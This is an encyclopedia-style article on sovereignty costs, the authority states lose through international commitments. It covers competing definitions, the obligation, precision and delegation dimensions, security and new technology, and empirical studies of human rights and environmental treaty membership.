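# Sovereignty costs as a reason states avoid binding international agreements

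## What a sovereignty cost is

A sovereignty cost is the authority or policy freedom a state loses when it accepts an international commitment. Scholars of international relations and international law use the idea to explain why governments that agree on a goal often write it into a declaration instead of a treaty, and sometimes refuse a treaty altogether. They apply it especially to national security and, more recently, to new technologies such as artificial intelligence.

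A sovereignty cost is a loss of authority or autonomy, which governments usually accept in the hope of gaining influence over problems they cannot manage alone. Roughly, authority is the final say over a country's policy, autonomy is the country's freedom to act, and influence is its ability to shape its own future. Concern about such losses is much older than the term. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson came home from the Paris peace talks with the Covenant of the League of Nations, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge set out to defeat it. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) presents that fight as a dispute about authority, autonomy and influence. The United States never joined the League.

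### Treaties, soft law and degrees of hardness

A treaty creates legal duties between the states that join it. A state joins by consenting, normally through ratification, and its own law determines who must approve the treaty. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Hathaway (2007) reported in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* that the United Nations' collection held more than 158,000 treaties and related actions.

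Soft law covers declarations, codes and other agreed texts that bind states in law only loosely or not at all, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that two large companies rarely negotiate a final agreement at length, sign it, and then declare that no court can enforce it. States routinely do this on matters of great importance to them.

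Lawyers disagree about where soft law begins. Guzman and Meyer count any legally binding text as hard law, even a vague treaty. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, prefer a sliding scale, on which weakness on any of three dimensions makes an agreement softer. The scale is better suited to studying sovereignty costs because a government that dislikes an agreement can weaken it in several ways.

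*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out three dimensions of legalization. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its conduct by the procedures of international law. Precision is how exactly the rule states what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much power states give a third party to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The paper rates a range of arrangements as high or low on each.

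| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

In their arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted exact, legally binding limits on their weapons but gave third parties hardly any power over the result.

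Each dimension takes something different from a state. Obligation removes the lawful option of changing course at will, precision removes room to interpret a promise loosely, and delegation gives another body the final decision. Precision can also reduce the loss from delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, observe that a precise mandate restrains the international body that receives it. The UN Security Council, by contrast, can act once it finds a "threat to the peace", and its power is broad partly because that phrase is vague. A state that fears an international body may therefore want more precision.

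Delegation is nonetheless common. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used a data set drawn from the UN Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often dispute settlement. States delegated to outside bodies more often when enforcement was difficult, when the future was uncertain, and when the parties were numerous or unlike one another. Governments seem to accept more delegation where cooperation is hardest, presumably because a third party is most useful there. This is evidence against the view that they avoid delegation whenever they can.

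### How the term developed

Hathaway traces the phrase to the political scientist Robert Pahre, who seems to have been the first to use it, in a 1994 article that discussed the European Recovery Program, the American aid plan for Europe after the Second World War. In 2000, Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* defined it as "the surrender of national discretion" that comes with giving power to an international authority.

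Moravcsik wanted to explain why governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950, when it set up an international commission and court to constrain how they treat people within their own borders. He argued that governments weigh the sovereignty cost against a benefit. Governments like to keep their discretion, and distrust independent judges even at home. The sovereignty cost is higher with an international judge, because traditions of rights differ more between countries than within one, and a single court has to override some of the differences. The change was especially large for Britain, which had no written list of rights and no constitutional court. The benefit is that the convention constrains future governments. A new democracy that fears a coup or a fascist revival gains a good deal from an outside court that would condemn one, but an old and secure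 democracy gains little.

The negotiating record fits this reasoning. Newly established democracies led the support for binding enforcement. Long-established democracies joined dictatorships and transitional regimes in opposing it, although they would support declarations and optional commitments. Moravcsik's explanation assumes that sovereignty costs were constant, or at least random, across governments, so that differences in benefits explain their positions. That assumption may be reasonable for human rights in postwar Europe, but it does not hold for weapons, where the same rule can impose a far higher cost on one state than on another.

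In the same year, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the term its widest meaning in an often-quoted article on hard and soft law. They describe a range of sovereignty costs. The lowest are "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", as when a government ends up with a lower tariff than it would have chosen. Costs are higher when a state loses authority over decisions in a whole area, as when an international panel rules on which food-safety measures are unfair barriers to trade. The highest come from deeper encroachments on the state itself. Bradley and Kelley, who draw on the same article, find the highest costs in matters of territory and in relations between a state and its citizens.

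### The dispute over what counts

Hathaway objects to the low end of that range. If a mere difference in outcome is a sovereignty cost, then every international rule that works has one, because it changes what states do. Taken literally, the definition would also cover any other event that changes an outcome. She prefers a narrower definition, which she describes as more widely accepted, in which a sovereignty cost is a reduction in a state's autonomy, or more exactly an intervention in its domestic structure of authority. Under this definition, an agreement that delegates nothing is very unlikely to have a sovereignty cost.

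Suppose two rival states agree by treaty to scrap a hundred missiles each, with no outside body involved. Under the broad definition, both bear a sovereignty cost because each ends up with fewer missiles than it would have kept. Under the autonomy definition, neither bears much of one because each government used its own authority to make the agreement. If the treaty also gives a foreign inspectorate the right to enter missile bases, there is a clear sovereignty cost under both definitions, and under the autonomy definition nearly all of it comes from the inspectorate.

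For security matters, both definitions have a fault. The broad one does not distinguish a government that has changed its mind from one that has lost the right to choose. The autonomy definition leaves out a real loss, because a flat ban binds later governments as well as the one that signed it, even without inspections. A workable middle definition counts the choices that a state could lawfully make before the agreement but not after it, plus any decision that passes to someone else. Under this definition, a government that halts a weapons programme by its own decision incurs no sovereignty cost. A government that promises the same halt by treaty incurs some, and one that also admits inspectors incurs more.

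Sovereignty costs are hard to define partly because the word sovereignty has several meanings. Jackson (2003), in *Sovereignty*, called the concept outdated. In a 1999 book, the political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four meanings. Domestic sovereignty is the organisation of authority and control inside a country. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses its borders. International legal sovereignty is standing as a state among other states, including the capacity to make treaties. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace settlement of 1648, is the exclusion of outsiders from a country's structures of authority.

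The same agreement can reduce sovereignty in one of Krasner's senses and increase it in another, so Bradley and Kelley consider "sovereignty costs" a potentially misleading term. A state exercises its legal sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and delegating to an international body may give it better control over the goods, pollutants and diseases that cross its borders. Complaints about sovereignty costs mostly concern Westphalian sovereignty.

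*National Sovereignty in an Interdependent World* gives a formal economic model in which a decision belongs to a country's internal affairs when the country's payoff from it does not depend on what outsiders do. Decisions in an arms race do not qualify, because each side's safety depends on the other's arsenal. This would imply that an arms treaty takes less from a government than it appears to, because the government never controlled the outcome alone. However, a government may still want to make the decision itself.

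### Consent and the gains from cooperation

Hathaway was answering a group of American scholars, nicknamed the New Sovereigntists, who think international law takes power from domestic lawmakers and gives it to distant officials. She replies that a treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and that in most cases a state can leave. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, can withdraw. If a state can end an arrangement, outsiders control the state only for as long as it lets them, and delegation is better understood as one more way for the state to use its own authority.

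She grants that consent does not resolve every conflict. The people who ratify a treaty may differ from those who pass ordinary laws, and may use the treaty to bypass them. Governments also change while their treaties stay in force. By her count, the 187 states with some form of constitution had adopted 261 entirely new ones since 1960. International bodies can develop in ways their founders did not plan, as the European Court of Justice arguably did when it ruled that European law takes priority over national law. A weak state may also consent because a strong one leaves it little choice. States can carry out most of her remedies themselves, by insisting on withdrawal clauses, renegotiating, or making their procedure for treaties more like their procedure for laws.

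Her last point is that a state also gains from binding itself. A settled border lets a government keep fewer troops on the frontier and lets its citizens build there without fear of losing what they build. Neither would be possible if each side could drop its promise whenever its preferences changed. Many commitments work like this, and over the longer term they can let a government do more.

The argument rebuts the claim that treaties rob states of their sovereignty. It does less to explain why states refuse treaties, because governments consider the sovereignty costs before they decide whether to consent. The power to withdraw also protects some things better than others. A government that withdraws can regain the authority to settle a trade dispute, but it cannot erase what foreign inspectors have learned at a weapons laboratory or recover the years in which a rival secretly broke the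 rules.

### What makes one commitment dearer than another

Bradley and Kelley give the most detailed account of how the cost varies. They define international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act, and they distinguish eight kinds of authority: legislative, adjudicative, regulatory, monitoring and enforcement, agenda-setting, research and advice, policy implementation, and the power to pass authority on to others. States tend to lose the most decision-making power when a body can make binding law without each state's ratification, or when a court's rulings take direct effect inside a country. Monitoring can also reduce autonomy, particularly when it involves physical intrusion on a state's territory. A body that only gives advice takes no formal power from states, but it gains a platform for pressing governments.

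Sovereignty costs also rise with the independence of an international body. A state has less control over an institution that has its own money, decides by majority vote and makes exit difficult. Under the Landmines Convention, for example, a majority of the member states present and voting can authorise a fact-finding mission, and the state in question must then, within limits, give it access to the areas and installations under its control.

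The same clause can impose very different sovereignty costs on two states. In theory, the Dominican Republic and Iran accept the same restrictions when they give authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Dominican Republic has neither the means nor the wish to build a nuclear weapon, so it gives up nothing it would have used. Bradley and Kelley regard what a state would have done without the agreement as the most important source of variation in sovereignty costs between states. If they are right, limits on a technology impose the highest sovereignty costs on the few countries that lead in it, whose participation matters most.

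### Why the cost is highest in security and new technology

Bradley and Kelley consider delegations on security particularly costly because they relate to the preservation of the state. A government can try to renegotiate a trade agreement that loses it money, but a misjudged arms agreement may leave it unable to defend the country, with no later chance to correct the mistake. Governments therefore have reason to plan for the worst case in security agreements, where a small chance of disaster can outweigh a likely gain.

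The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American institute, states this concern in absolute terms in *The Interdependence of National Security and National Sovereignty*. It holds that the United States cannot keep its sovereignty if it cedes any authority over its national security decisions to other nations or international bodies. American practice has been less absolute. Washington's arms treaties with Moscow tightly limited the number and type of its weapons, but they gave outside bodies little authority, which is what the Heritage Foundation objects to.

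The need for military secrecy raises the sovereignty cost of arms agreements. A rival can secretly break an agreement, so its promise gives little assurance without a way to check it. Checking requires a state to let outsiders see sites, designs and stocks that it hides because an enemy could copy them or plan an attack on them. More access gives each state more assurance about the other but exposes more of its own secrets, a trade-off that recurs throughout the history of weapons inspections.

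Another difficulty is that rivals compare themselves with each other. Two trading partners can both be content when one gains somewhat more, but between military rivals the gap is itself a danger. If a treaty caps both sides at the same level, a side that was well ahead when it signed gives up an advantage, while the other gives up very little. Inspections can be similarly lopsided if one side has more worth hiding.

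States also don't know what a forgone choice about new technology would have been worth. Generals have some idea of the value of an extra tank division, but a government that renounces an unproven technology may be giving up nothing or the decisive weapon of the next generation. Even modest commitments can restrict a state more than it expected. Bradley and Kelley describe how the United States agreed in the late 1960s to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under a treaty on consular relations. The treaty mostly dealt with matters between states, such as the immunity of consuls, but from the late 1990s the court used its clause on notifying arrested foreigners of their rights to rule on American death-penalty cases. The United States withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over such disputes in 2005.

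This last step in the argument is weaker than the others. An unknown future value raises the cost of binding oneself, but it also raises the benefit of binding a rival, who might find the decisive weapon first. Guzman and Meyer make the general point that soft law loosens every state's commitments, so whether it lowers a particular state's risk depends on the case. A new field with no military use may carry little sovereignty cost. Bradley and Kelley count air-traffic rules and postal cooperation among the relatively uncontroversial delegations, and expect lower costs in outer space, where states have fewer traditional prerogatives to lose. Governments are most reluctant when the technology is uncertain and they face a military rival.

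### A worked example

In this argument, a government weighs the benefit of each available form of agreement, which is mostly the restraint it gains from other states, against the sovereignty cost. It picks the form whose benefit exceeds its sovereignty cost by the most. The figures below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Form of agreement | Benefit | Sovereignty cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
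| Declaration | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Treaty without inspection | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Treaty with inspection | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Treaty with inspection, high security stakes | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The declaration brings a little restraint at a small cost, since even a non-binding promise exposes a government to pressure at home and abroad. The treaty without inspection makes the promise a legal duty, which raises the cost to 9 but adds only 5 to the benefit because the other side can still cheat unseen. Adding inspection raises the cost to 25, but it also raises the benefit to 40 because it makes the other side's restraint believable. The government therefore chooses the inspected treaty.

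Now suppose that the subject touches national security closely enough to raise the cost of inspection from 25 to 35. The inspected treaty is then worth 40 − 35 = 5, so the government chooses the declaration, which is worth 8. The availability of soft law can therefore keep a state out of a treaty that would have left it better off than no agreement at all. The government will prefer the treaty again only if negotiators push the cost below 32, for instance by limiting what inspectors may see, or keep the cost at 35 and raise the benefit above 43.

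The example also exposes a weakness in the theory, because observers see a government's choice but not the benefit and cost behind it. The government would also reject a treaty with a benefit of 30 and a cost of 25, since its net value is the same 5. A refusal may therefore mean that the sovereignty cost was high or that the government expected little benefit from the treaty. Inferring a high cost from the refusal and then using that cost to explain the refusal is circular.

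### Rival explanations

Several other accounts explain why states prefer soft law, and they compete with sovereignty costs in every case.

- **Uncertainty.** States may doubt that today's rules will suit tomorrow's conditions, and Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law then lets them revise the rules without a formal renegotiation.
- **Negotiating cost.** Soft law is easier and cheaper to agree, as Shaffer and Pollack note in their review of the field, while binding commitments encourage states to bargain hard and at length.
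- **Avoiding ratification.** A declaration spares a government the trouble of winning over its legislature, though Guzman and Meyer think that scholars overrate this motive, because many governments face no independent legislature and American presidents have other legal routes.
- **Hard verification.** Where nobody can tell whether the other side is complying, a binding text adds little to a declaration, whatever it costs in sovereignty.
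- **Power.** Strong states that disagree about who should gain may promote competing texts to undermine each other's rules, which is the pattern that Shaffer and Pollack emphasise.

Guzman and Meyer argue that breaking hard law brings retaliation and reputational damage, which hurt the violator without giving the other side an equal gain. States that expect some violations may therefore choose a softer agreement to limit their joint losses.

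Each of these explanations implies different behaviour by governments. If ratification were the obstacle, governments without a troublesome legislature would sign binding texts freely. If uncertainty were the obstacle, a clause allowing regular review and easy exit should largely satisfy the objectors. Concerns about verification are harder to separate from concerns about sovereignty, because the checks that would make a treaty work are often the most intrusive. An inexpensive, unobtrusive method of checking would help to tell them apart, since a government that worried only about cheating should then be ready to sign.

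### Four predictions

If sovereignty costs do much of the work, they should leave traces in how governments negotiate. Four follow from the reasoning above.

1. **A state refuses from others limits that it will impose on itself.** Its policy is the same in both cases, and only the authority over it differs. President Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 and then gave up on ratification after the invasion of Afghanistan. As Guzman and Meyer recount, the Reagan administration announced that it would not ratify the treaty either, but kept to its limits for as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides observed them for several years. The case is suggestive only, since Senate politics could produce the same behaviour.

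2. **A state objects most to delegation and inspection.** These hand decisions or access to outsiders, so they should draw more resistance than the substance of the rules. The Genocide Convention sends disputes between its members to the International Court of Justice, and Hathaway notes that large numbers of states ratified the convention while opting out of that clause. They accepted the duty and refused the judge. A government whose real quarrel was with the goal would object to the duty itself.

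3. **A state softens the form or narrows the scope before it walks away.** Each such change lowers the cost and keeps part of the benefit, so a government should try them before it gives up. It may ask for a declaration in place of a treaty, for vaguer wording, or for a carve-out, meaning a clause that leaves a subject such as national security outside the agreement. It may also ratify with reservations. Hathaway describes the United States as having joined both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture on terms that made its commitments unenforceable. Half measures of this kind can also be a way of collecting credit for joining, which makes this the prediction most open to other readings.

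4. **A state pays the cost when others' restraint is worth more.** Refusal should give way once the benefit is large enough, as it did for the states that accepted binding trade rulings in return for access to the markets of some 150 other members of the World Trade Organization. A government that still refused when the gain was plainly larger would be acting on principle, in the manner of the Heritage Foundation's argument, or for some reason unrelated to sovereignty. Testing this requires a reading of the cost that does not come from the government's own choice, and scholars have looked for one by scoring agreements on their written design.

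## Measuring sovereignty costs in human rights and environmental treaties

Researchers need to compare many agreements and many states to measure sovereignty costs independently of governments' own choices. Human rights treaties provide both, but they are hard to explain if governments weigh costs against benefits.

A government that joins a human rights treaty lets outsiders examine how it treats its own people and receives only other governments' promises to treat theirs decently, whereas a trade agreement gives it lower tariffs abroad in return for lowering its own. Hathaway, in *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), asks how the Zimbabwean government's torture of its own citizens affects Denmark's national interests. Yet about three-quarters of the world's states had joined both of the main United Nations covenants on human rights by 2000, as Cole notes in *Sovereignty Relinquished* (2004).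 The best-behaved states did not always join first. Afghanistan and Colombia, where the state regularly practised torture, ratified the Convention against Torture in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland waited until the second half of the 1990s.

### Why a government might want the cost

Moravcsik argues that new democracies use an international court to constrain later governments. On this view, known as the lock-in argument, the government wants to lose discretion, because a commitment that a later government could easily ignore would offer no protection.

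Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, give two other reasons why a new democracy might accept sovereignty costs. The first is to signal commitment to citizens who lived under a dictatorship, foreign companies and other governments, all of whom have reason to doubt a new regime's promises. Joining an institution that can expose or punish the regime is more convincing than joining one without those powers, which a dictator could do just as easily. The second is that established democracies offer aid or the prospect of membership in more exclusive organisations as an inducement. The European Union, for example, all but requires applicants to join various human rights bodies first.

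All three motives imply that democratising states should choose the institutions with the highest sovereignty costs and show no particular preference for undemanding ones. Researchers cannot observe the motives directly, however, so evidence of this pattern would not show which motive produced it. The motive matters because a state that accepts a human rights court to join the European Union is making an ordinary exchange, and its choice is weak evidence about whether it wants to bind its successors.

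### Three treaties with increasing supervision

Cole compared three treaties that protect overlapping rights under different degrees of supervision to test what governments are willing to accept. He followed more than 130 countries from 1966 to 1999 and estimated each country's chance of joining in a given year.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has the weakest supervision. Members report on their own conduct within two years and then every five years. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is supervised more closely, because its Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, can demand a report at any time. Members may also agree to let other states bring complaints against them. By 2001, 47 states had agreed, but no state had ever used the procedure. The covenant's First Optional Protocol is the most intrusive of the three, since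 it lets individuals complain to the committee about their own government. By April 2004 the committee had received 1,279 complaints concerning 77 countries. It had decided 349 for the complainant and 103 for the state, and had ruled 362 inadmissible.

Two schools of thought imply that a government's actual record should matter more to whether it joins a treaty as supervision tightens. Realists hold that states join only the treaties they mean to obey. Sociologists who study what they call the world polity hold that states often join to look respectable, and can keep up the pretence only while nobody checks.

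A good human rights record strongly predicted joining the protocol but did not predict joining either covenant. Cole had expected the effect to grow steadily from one treaty to the next, but he found almost no difference between the two covenants. He attributes this to the fact that states had not used the procedure for filing complaints against each other. A state that accuses another of abuse weakens a norm that also protects it, so governments could safely ignore the threat. Individuals with grievances have no such reason to hold back. If Cole is right, the sovereignty cost of a clause depends heavily on who can invoke it, and a power that only other governments can use may impose almost no cost.

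The subject matter of the covenants affected states' decisions to join much less than their supervision did. Communist governments had championed economic rights and resisted civil ones during the drafting, but they were no less likely than other governments to join the civil covenant. Western states were not reliably more likely to join it either.

In the first three years after a communist regime fell, the new government was far more likely than other states to join both covenants, but no more likely to join the protocol. This fits poorly with the lock-in argument, which implies that a government wanting to bind its successors would join the most binding text right away. Cole suggests that the new governments were wary of exposing bad practices they had inherited along with their institutions. The three-year window may also partly explain the result. States that joined the protocol did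 so on average about four years after joining the covenant, so the window would miss many states that meant to join both.

States that belonged to more international organisations were more likely to join the covenants but less likely to join the protocol. Cole tentatively suggests that governments with long experience of international bodies are better at recognising costly commitments.

### A ten-point index

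Cole could compare only three texts. Hafner-Burton and colleagues wanted a score that would work for any human rights institution, whether a treaty or an organisation. The one earlier measure they knew of, from Cole's later work in 2009, covered three UN treaties and combined how far a state had committed itself with how closely the treaty supervised its members.

The sample includes 57 intergovernmental organisations that had announced a human rights aim and 36 UN treaties and protocols, all from 1945 to 2000. Some of the organisations specialise in human rights, while others, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, focus mainly on other work. The sample excludes bodies with rotating seats, because states do not really choose to join them. For the purposes of the data, a state is a member of a court only if it had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

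They then asked ten yes-or-no questions about each institution, grouped under precision, delegation and obligation, and gave one point for every yes, for a score from 0 to 10. This measure is design-based, meaning that it depends on an agreement's written features and not on what later happens to its members. The table shows scores for the League of Arab States, the UN convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW), and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body with 56 participating states at the time of the study.

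| Question | Arab League | CEDAW | OSCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | | | |
| Is human rights its only subject? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it have a body devoted to human rights? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do its rules refer to specific law? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Delegation** | | | |
| Does it report formally on human rights? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it hold annual meetings on them? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can it call extra meetings on them? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
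| Does it formally consult non-governmental organisations? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Obligation** | | | |
| Does it have an enforcement mechanism? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Must members meet a human rights standard to join? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Must members be democracies to join? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **8** |

The Arab League gets its two points for its Permanent Arab Committee for Human Rights and its power to call emergency meetings. CEDAW has a committee that meets often, receives reports from members and hears from non-governmental organisations, but it cannot expel members or issue a court ruling. A state that accepts the convention's first optional protocol, which allows individual complaints, gets one extra point in the year it does so. The OSCE meets nearly every criterion on the list. It loses one point because it deals with more than human rights, and another because it sets no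 democratic test for entry.

The OSCE scores high even though it grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which Abbott and colleagues rated low on obligation because it was not legally binding. None of the ten questions asks whether a commitment is legally binding. The three questions under obligation cover enforcement and entry requirements, so a political arrangement with an active secretariat can outscore a ratified treaty. This is a serious gap for studying why states prefer declarations to treaties.

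### Who accepts the costlier institutions

For each country and year, Hafner-Burton and colleagues added up the scores of the institutions the country joined, which gave them 6,157 country-years from 173 countries. In many of these years a country joined nothing and scored zero, so they used a two-stage model and estimated both stages together. The first stage estimates whether a country joins any human rights institution in a given year, and the second estimates how much sovereignty cost it takes on. Without that separation, a country that joins everything would look like one that seeks out demanding institutions.

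The study classified governments on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy, with a middle band. A country counted as democratising if, over five years, it had moved out of autocracy or risen from the middle band into democracy. The model also controlled for earlier memberships, region, the age of the state, a communist past, the relative power of the United States and ongoing military disputes.

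In the first stage, there was no detectable difference between stable democracies, stable autocracies and countries in transition in how likely they were to join an institution. In the second stage, the estimated effect for democratising states was three times as large as for any other type of government. A country moving to democracy chooses institutions with an estimated sovereignty cost roughly double what other countries accept.

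The doubling is probably the least secure part of the result. The coefficient for democratising states is 0.293, which in a model of this kind corresponds by itself to a cost about a third higher than a stable autocracy accepts (e^0.293 ≈ 1.34). The larger figure comes from predictions based on the whole model. A democratic transition raised the accepted cost by more than 70 per cent for organisations but only about 30 per cent for treaties when the two were analysed separately. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. It held when members of the European Union were excluded, and when the model controlled for national income, foreign aid and each country's record of repression.

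This finding complicates the idea that sovereignty costs only deter states, because governments that wanted their commitments to be believed sought those costs out. It is doubtful that the same could happen in national security. Binding commitments appeal to a government that fears its successors more than it values their freedom of action. A new democracy may well feel that way about its police and prisons, but freedom of action in defence protects the country against foreign threats, and few governments would want to deny it to their successors.

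### States in military disputes

In the same model, countries in militarised disputes were as likely as others to join a human rights institution, but they accepted lower sovereignty costs when they did. The data set defines a militarised dispute as a confrontation between states that involves the threat, display or use of force. Each ongoing dispute is associated with a modest reduction in the sovereignty cost accepted, about 5 per cent, so a country with four would accept roughly 18 per cent less than an otherwise similar country at peace.

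The paper suggests two reasons why states involved in disputes might be less likely to join. Institutions may be reluctant to admit a belligerent state, or a state under threat may see a conflict between its security and the rights of individuals, and so avoid intrusive commitments. The dispute effect appears for treaties, most of which any state may join, but not for organisations, many of which select their members. Reluctance to admit belligerent states should have produced the opposite pattern, so the evidence favours the second explanation. Rivalry with other states seems to make governments more protective of their discretion even in a field unrelated to weapons.

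This effect is uncertain. It shrinks by half and loses statistical significance once the model includes ratings of each country's human rights record, although that version is a less sensitive test because missing ratings cut the number of observations by about half. The model also does not control for each country's military power, which could explain part of the effect. Great powers get into more disputes than small states, and they may dislike outside supervision for reasons unrelated to any particular quarrel. Civil wars, tested separately, made no difference.

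### What the index does not capture

Adding up scores is a problem because a state that joins three undemanding institutions in one year, each scoring 2, gets the same total as a state that joins CEDAW alone. The reported correlation between the number of organisations a state joined and its sovereignty cost score is 0.93, so the score is largely a count of memberships. Rerunning the model with the average score of the institutions joined, and then with the highest, gave nearly identical results. The average is a fair answer to the objection because it does not rise merely when a state joins more bodies, but the published estimates still use the sum.

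The equal weights are harder to defend. The article notes that the European Court of Human Rights can overturn domestic laws, but that power gets one point, the same as an annual meeting on human rights. No government would treat the two as equivalent. The questions are also loosely grouped. The article discusses enforcement as a form of delegation but scores it under obligation. This does not affect the total, but it makes the three subtotals a poor basis for conclusions.

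A larger limit applies to any measure based on treaty design. CEDAW scores 6 for every state that joins it, whether the state's laws already treat men and women equally or it would have to rewrite its family code. The authors acknowledge that features which tend to raise sovereignty costs do not always raise the costs that members actually bear. The index measures what an institution could do to a member on paper, but what the member stands to lose depends on how far it is from compliance and whether anyone will make it change.

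### Promises that nobody enforces

Hathaway had built a theory around those two quantities ten years earlier. She objected to Moravcsik's simplifying assumption of a uniform cost and to the common view that states avoid treaties they are breaking. In her account, a government discounts the amount it would have to change by the chance that it will really have to. In an invented example, a dictatorship that would need to make 10 units of change and faces a 5 per cent chance of being held to its promise has an expected cost of 0.5. A democracy that needs only 2 units of change but faces a 90 per cent chance has an expected cost of 1.8, so the worse offender has the lower expected cost.

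Most human rights treaties have little international enforcement, so whether a state is held to its promises depends on domestic courts, the press and campaign groups. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) describes how a treaty takes discretion from the executive and gives it to the legislature that implements the text and the judges who interpret it. Part of what governments call a loss of sovereignty is therefore a transfer of power within the country. Some leaders may welcome it, for instance to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. Joining a treaty can also require real changes from democracies. Hathaway's data contain 1,051 country-years in which a democracy faced reports of torture.

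Her earlier article uses data on 166 countries over forty years to compare how often countries with better and worse human rights ratings belonged to six treaties or clauses. The percentages are shares of country-years.

| Treaty or clause | Better ratings | Worse ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | 41% | 47% |
| Article 22 of that convention (individual complaints) | 22% | 6% |
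| Genocide Convention | 48% | 38% |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 71% | 64% |
| Optional Protocol to that covenant (individual complaints) | 43% | 35% |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | 65% | 55% |

Countries with worse torture ratings were slightly more likely to have joined the torture convention itself. On Article 22, which lets victims complain to an international committee, the relationship reverses, and countries with better ratings were almost four times as likely to have accepted it. Governments with something to hide accepted the prohibition and refused the complaints procedure, which fits the prediction that states object more to delegation than to the substance of a rule. (The gap for the Genocide Convention is too uncertain to count as a difference.)

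The difference between democracies and other governments is even larger. Among non-democracies, 40 per cent of those with worse torture ratings had ratified the torture convention, compared with 24 per cent of those with better ratings. Non-democracies hardly ever accepted Article 22, whatever their record. Among democracies, 40 per cent of those with better ratings had accepted the article, compared with only 6 per cent of those with worse ratings. A democracy that tortured had good reason to expect its own citizens to use the procedure.

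Democracies with worse ratings had nevertheless joined the main torture convention about as often as those with better ratings, which her theory did not predict. She explains this with the lock-in argument. New democracies with bad inherited records appear to have joined to break with the past. The regime was less than ten years old in 78 per cent of cases among democracies with worse ratings, compared with 31 per cent among the others.

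These are simple comparisons of percentages that do not control for wealth, region or time, and Hathaway presents them as preliminary. Cole found that a good record strongly predicts joining the Optional Protocol, but in Hathaway's figures that relationship disappears once democracies and non-democracies are separated. Within each group, countries with worse ratings for fair trials had joined slightly more often. Cole's test is stronger because it compares only states that already belonged to the covenant and controls for several other differences. However, Cole rates countries on general repression and Hathaway rates them on fair trials, so a bad record does not mean the same thing in both studies.

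Hathaway's argument implies that domestic enforcement is weaker for security agreements, because it depends on journalists, courts and campaigners seeing what the government is doing. They can find a rigged trial, but they have much more trouble finding out what happens inside a weapons laboratory. Even in a democracy, citizens struggle to hold the government to its arms control promises, so more of the enforcement has to come from foreign inspectors, whose access governments resist most.

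### Stricter environmental treaties

Environmental treaties allow a broader test, because there are hundreds of them and most states can join the global ones. Scholars have long supposed that negotiators must choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the well-known example of the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, whose negotiators won agreement by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution rose.

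Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), argued that depth has several components that could affect membership differently. They coded the texts of 211 global environmental agreements and counted each one's ratifications by 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Effect on number of ratifications |
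|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Assistance to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance to developing countries | 648% more |
| A secretariat of its own | 34% fewer |

Numerical targets deterred states from joining more than monitoring and enforcement did. Precise promises raise the cost of carrying out a treaty and leave less room to adapt when circumstances change. Treaties with dispute settlement provisions, which hand decisions to a third party, tended to have more members. These results suggest that delegation is not what governments dislike most. They also help explain Koremenos's finding that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, since a neutral procedure can protect a state against false accusations as well as expose its own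 breaches.

The study cautions that its coding records only whether a treaty has monitoring and enforcement provisions, and that most of those in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal. If so, states would have no reason to fear them, and the study cannot show how states would respond to unannounced inspections. Cole had the same difficulty with the complaints procedure that no government ever used.

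The very large figure for assistance to developing countries may partly reflect negotiators' ambition and not the money, since they are likely to include such aid in treaties they hope the whole world will join. Even so, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which combines exact targets with monitoring, enforcement and a fund to help poorer members, had 164 ratifications by the study's count. A large enough benefit can evidently outweigh the sovereignty costs of a demanding text, as the cost-benefit account of sovereignty predicts.

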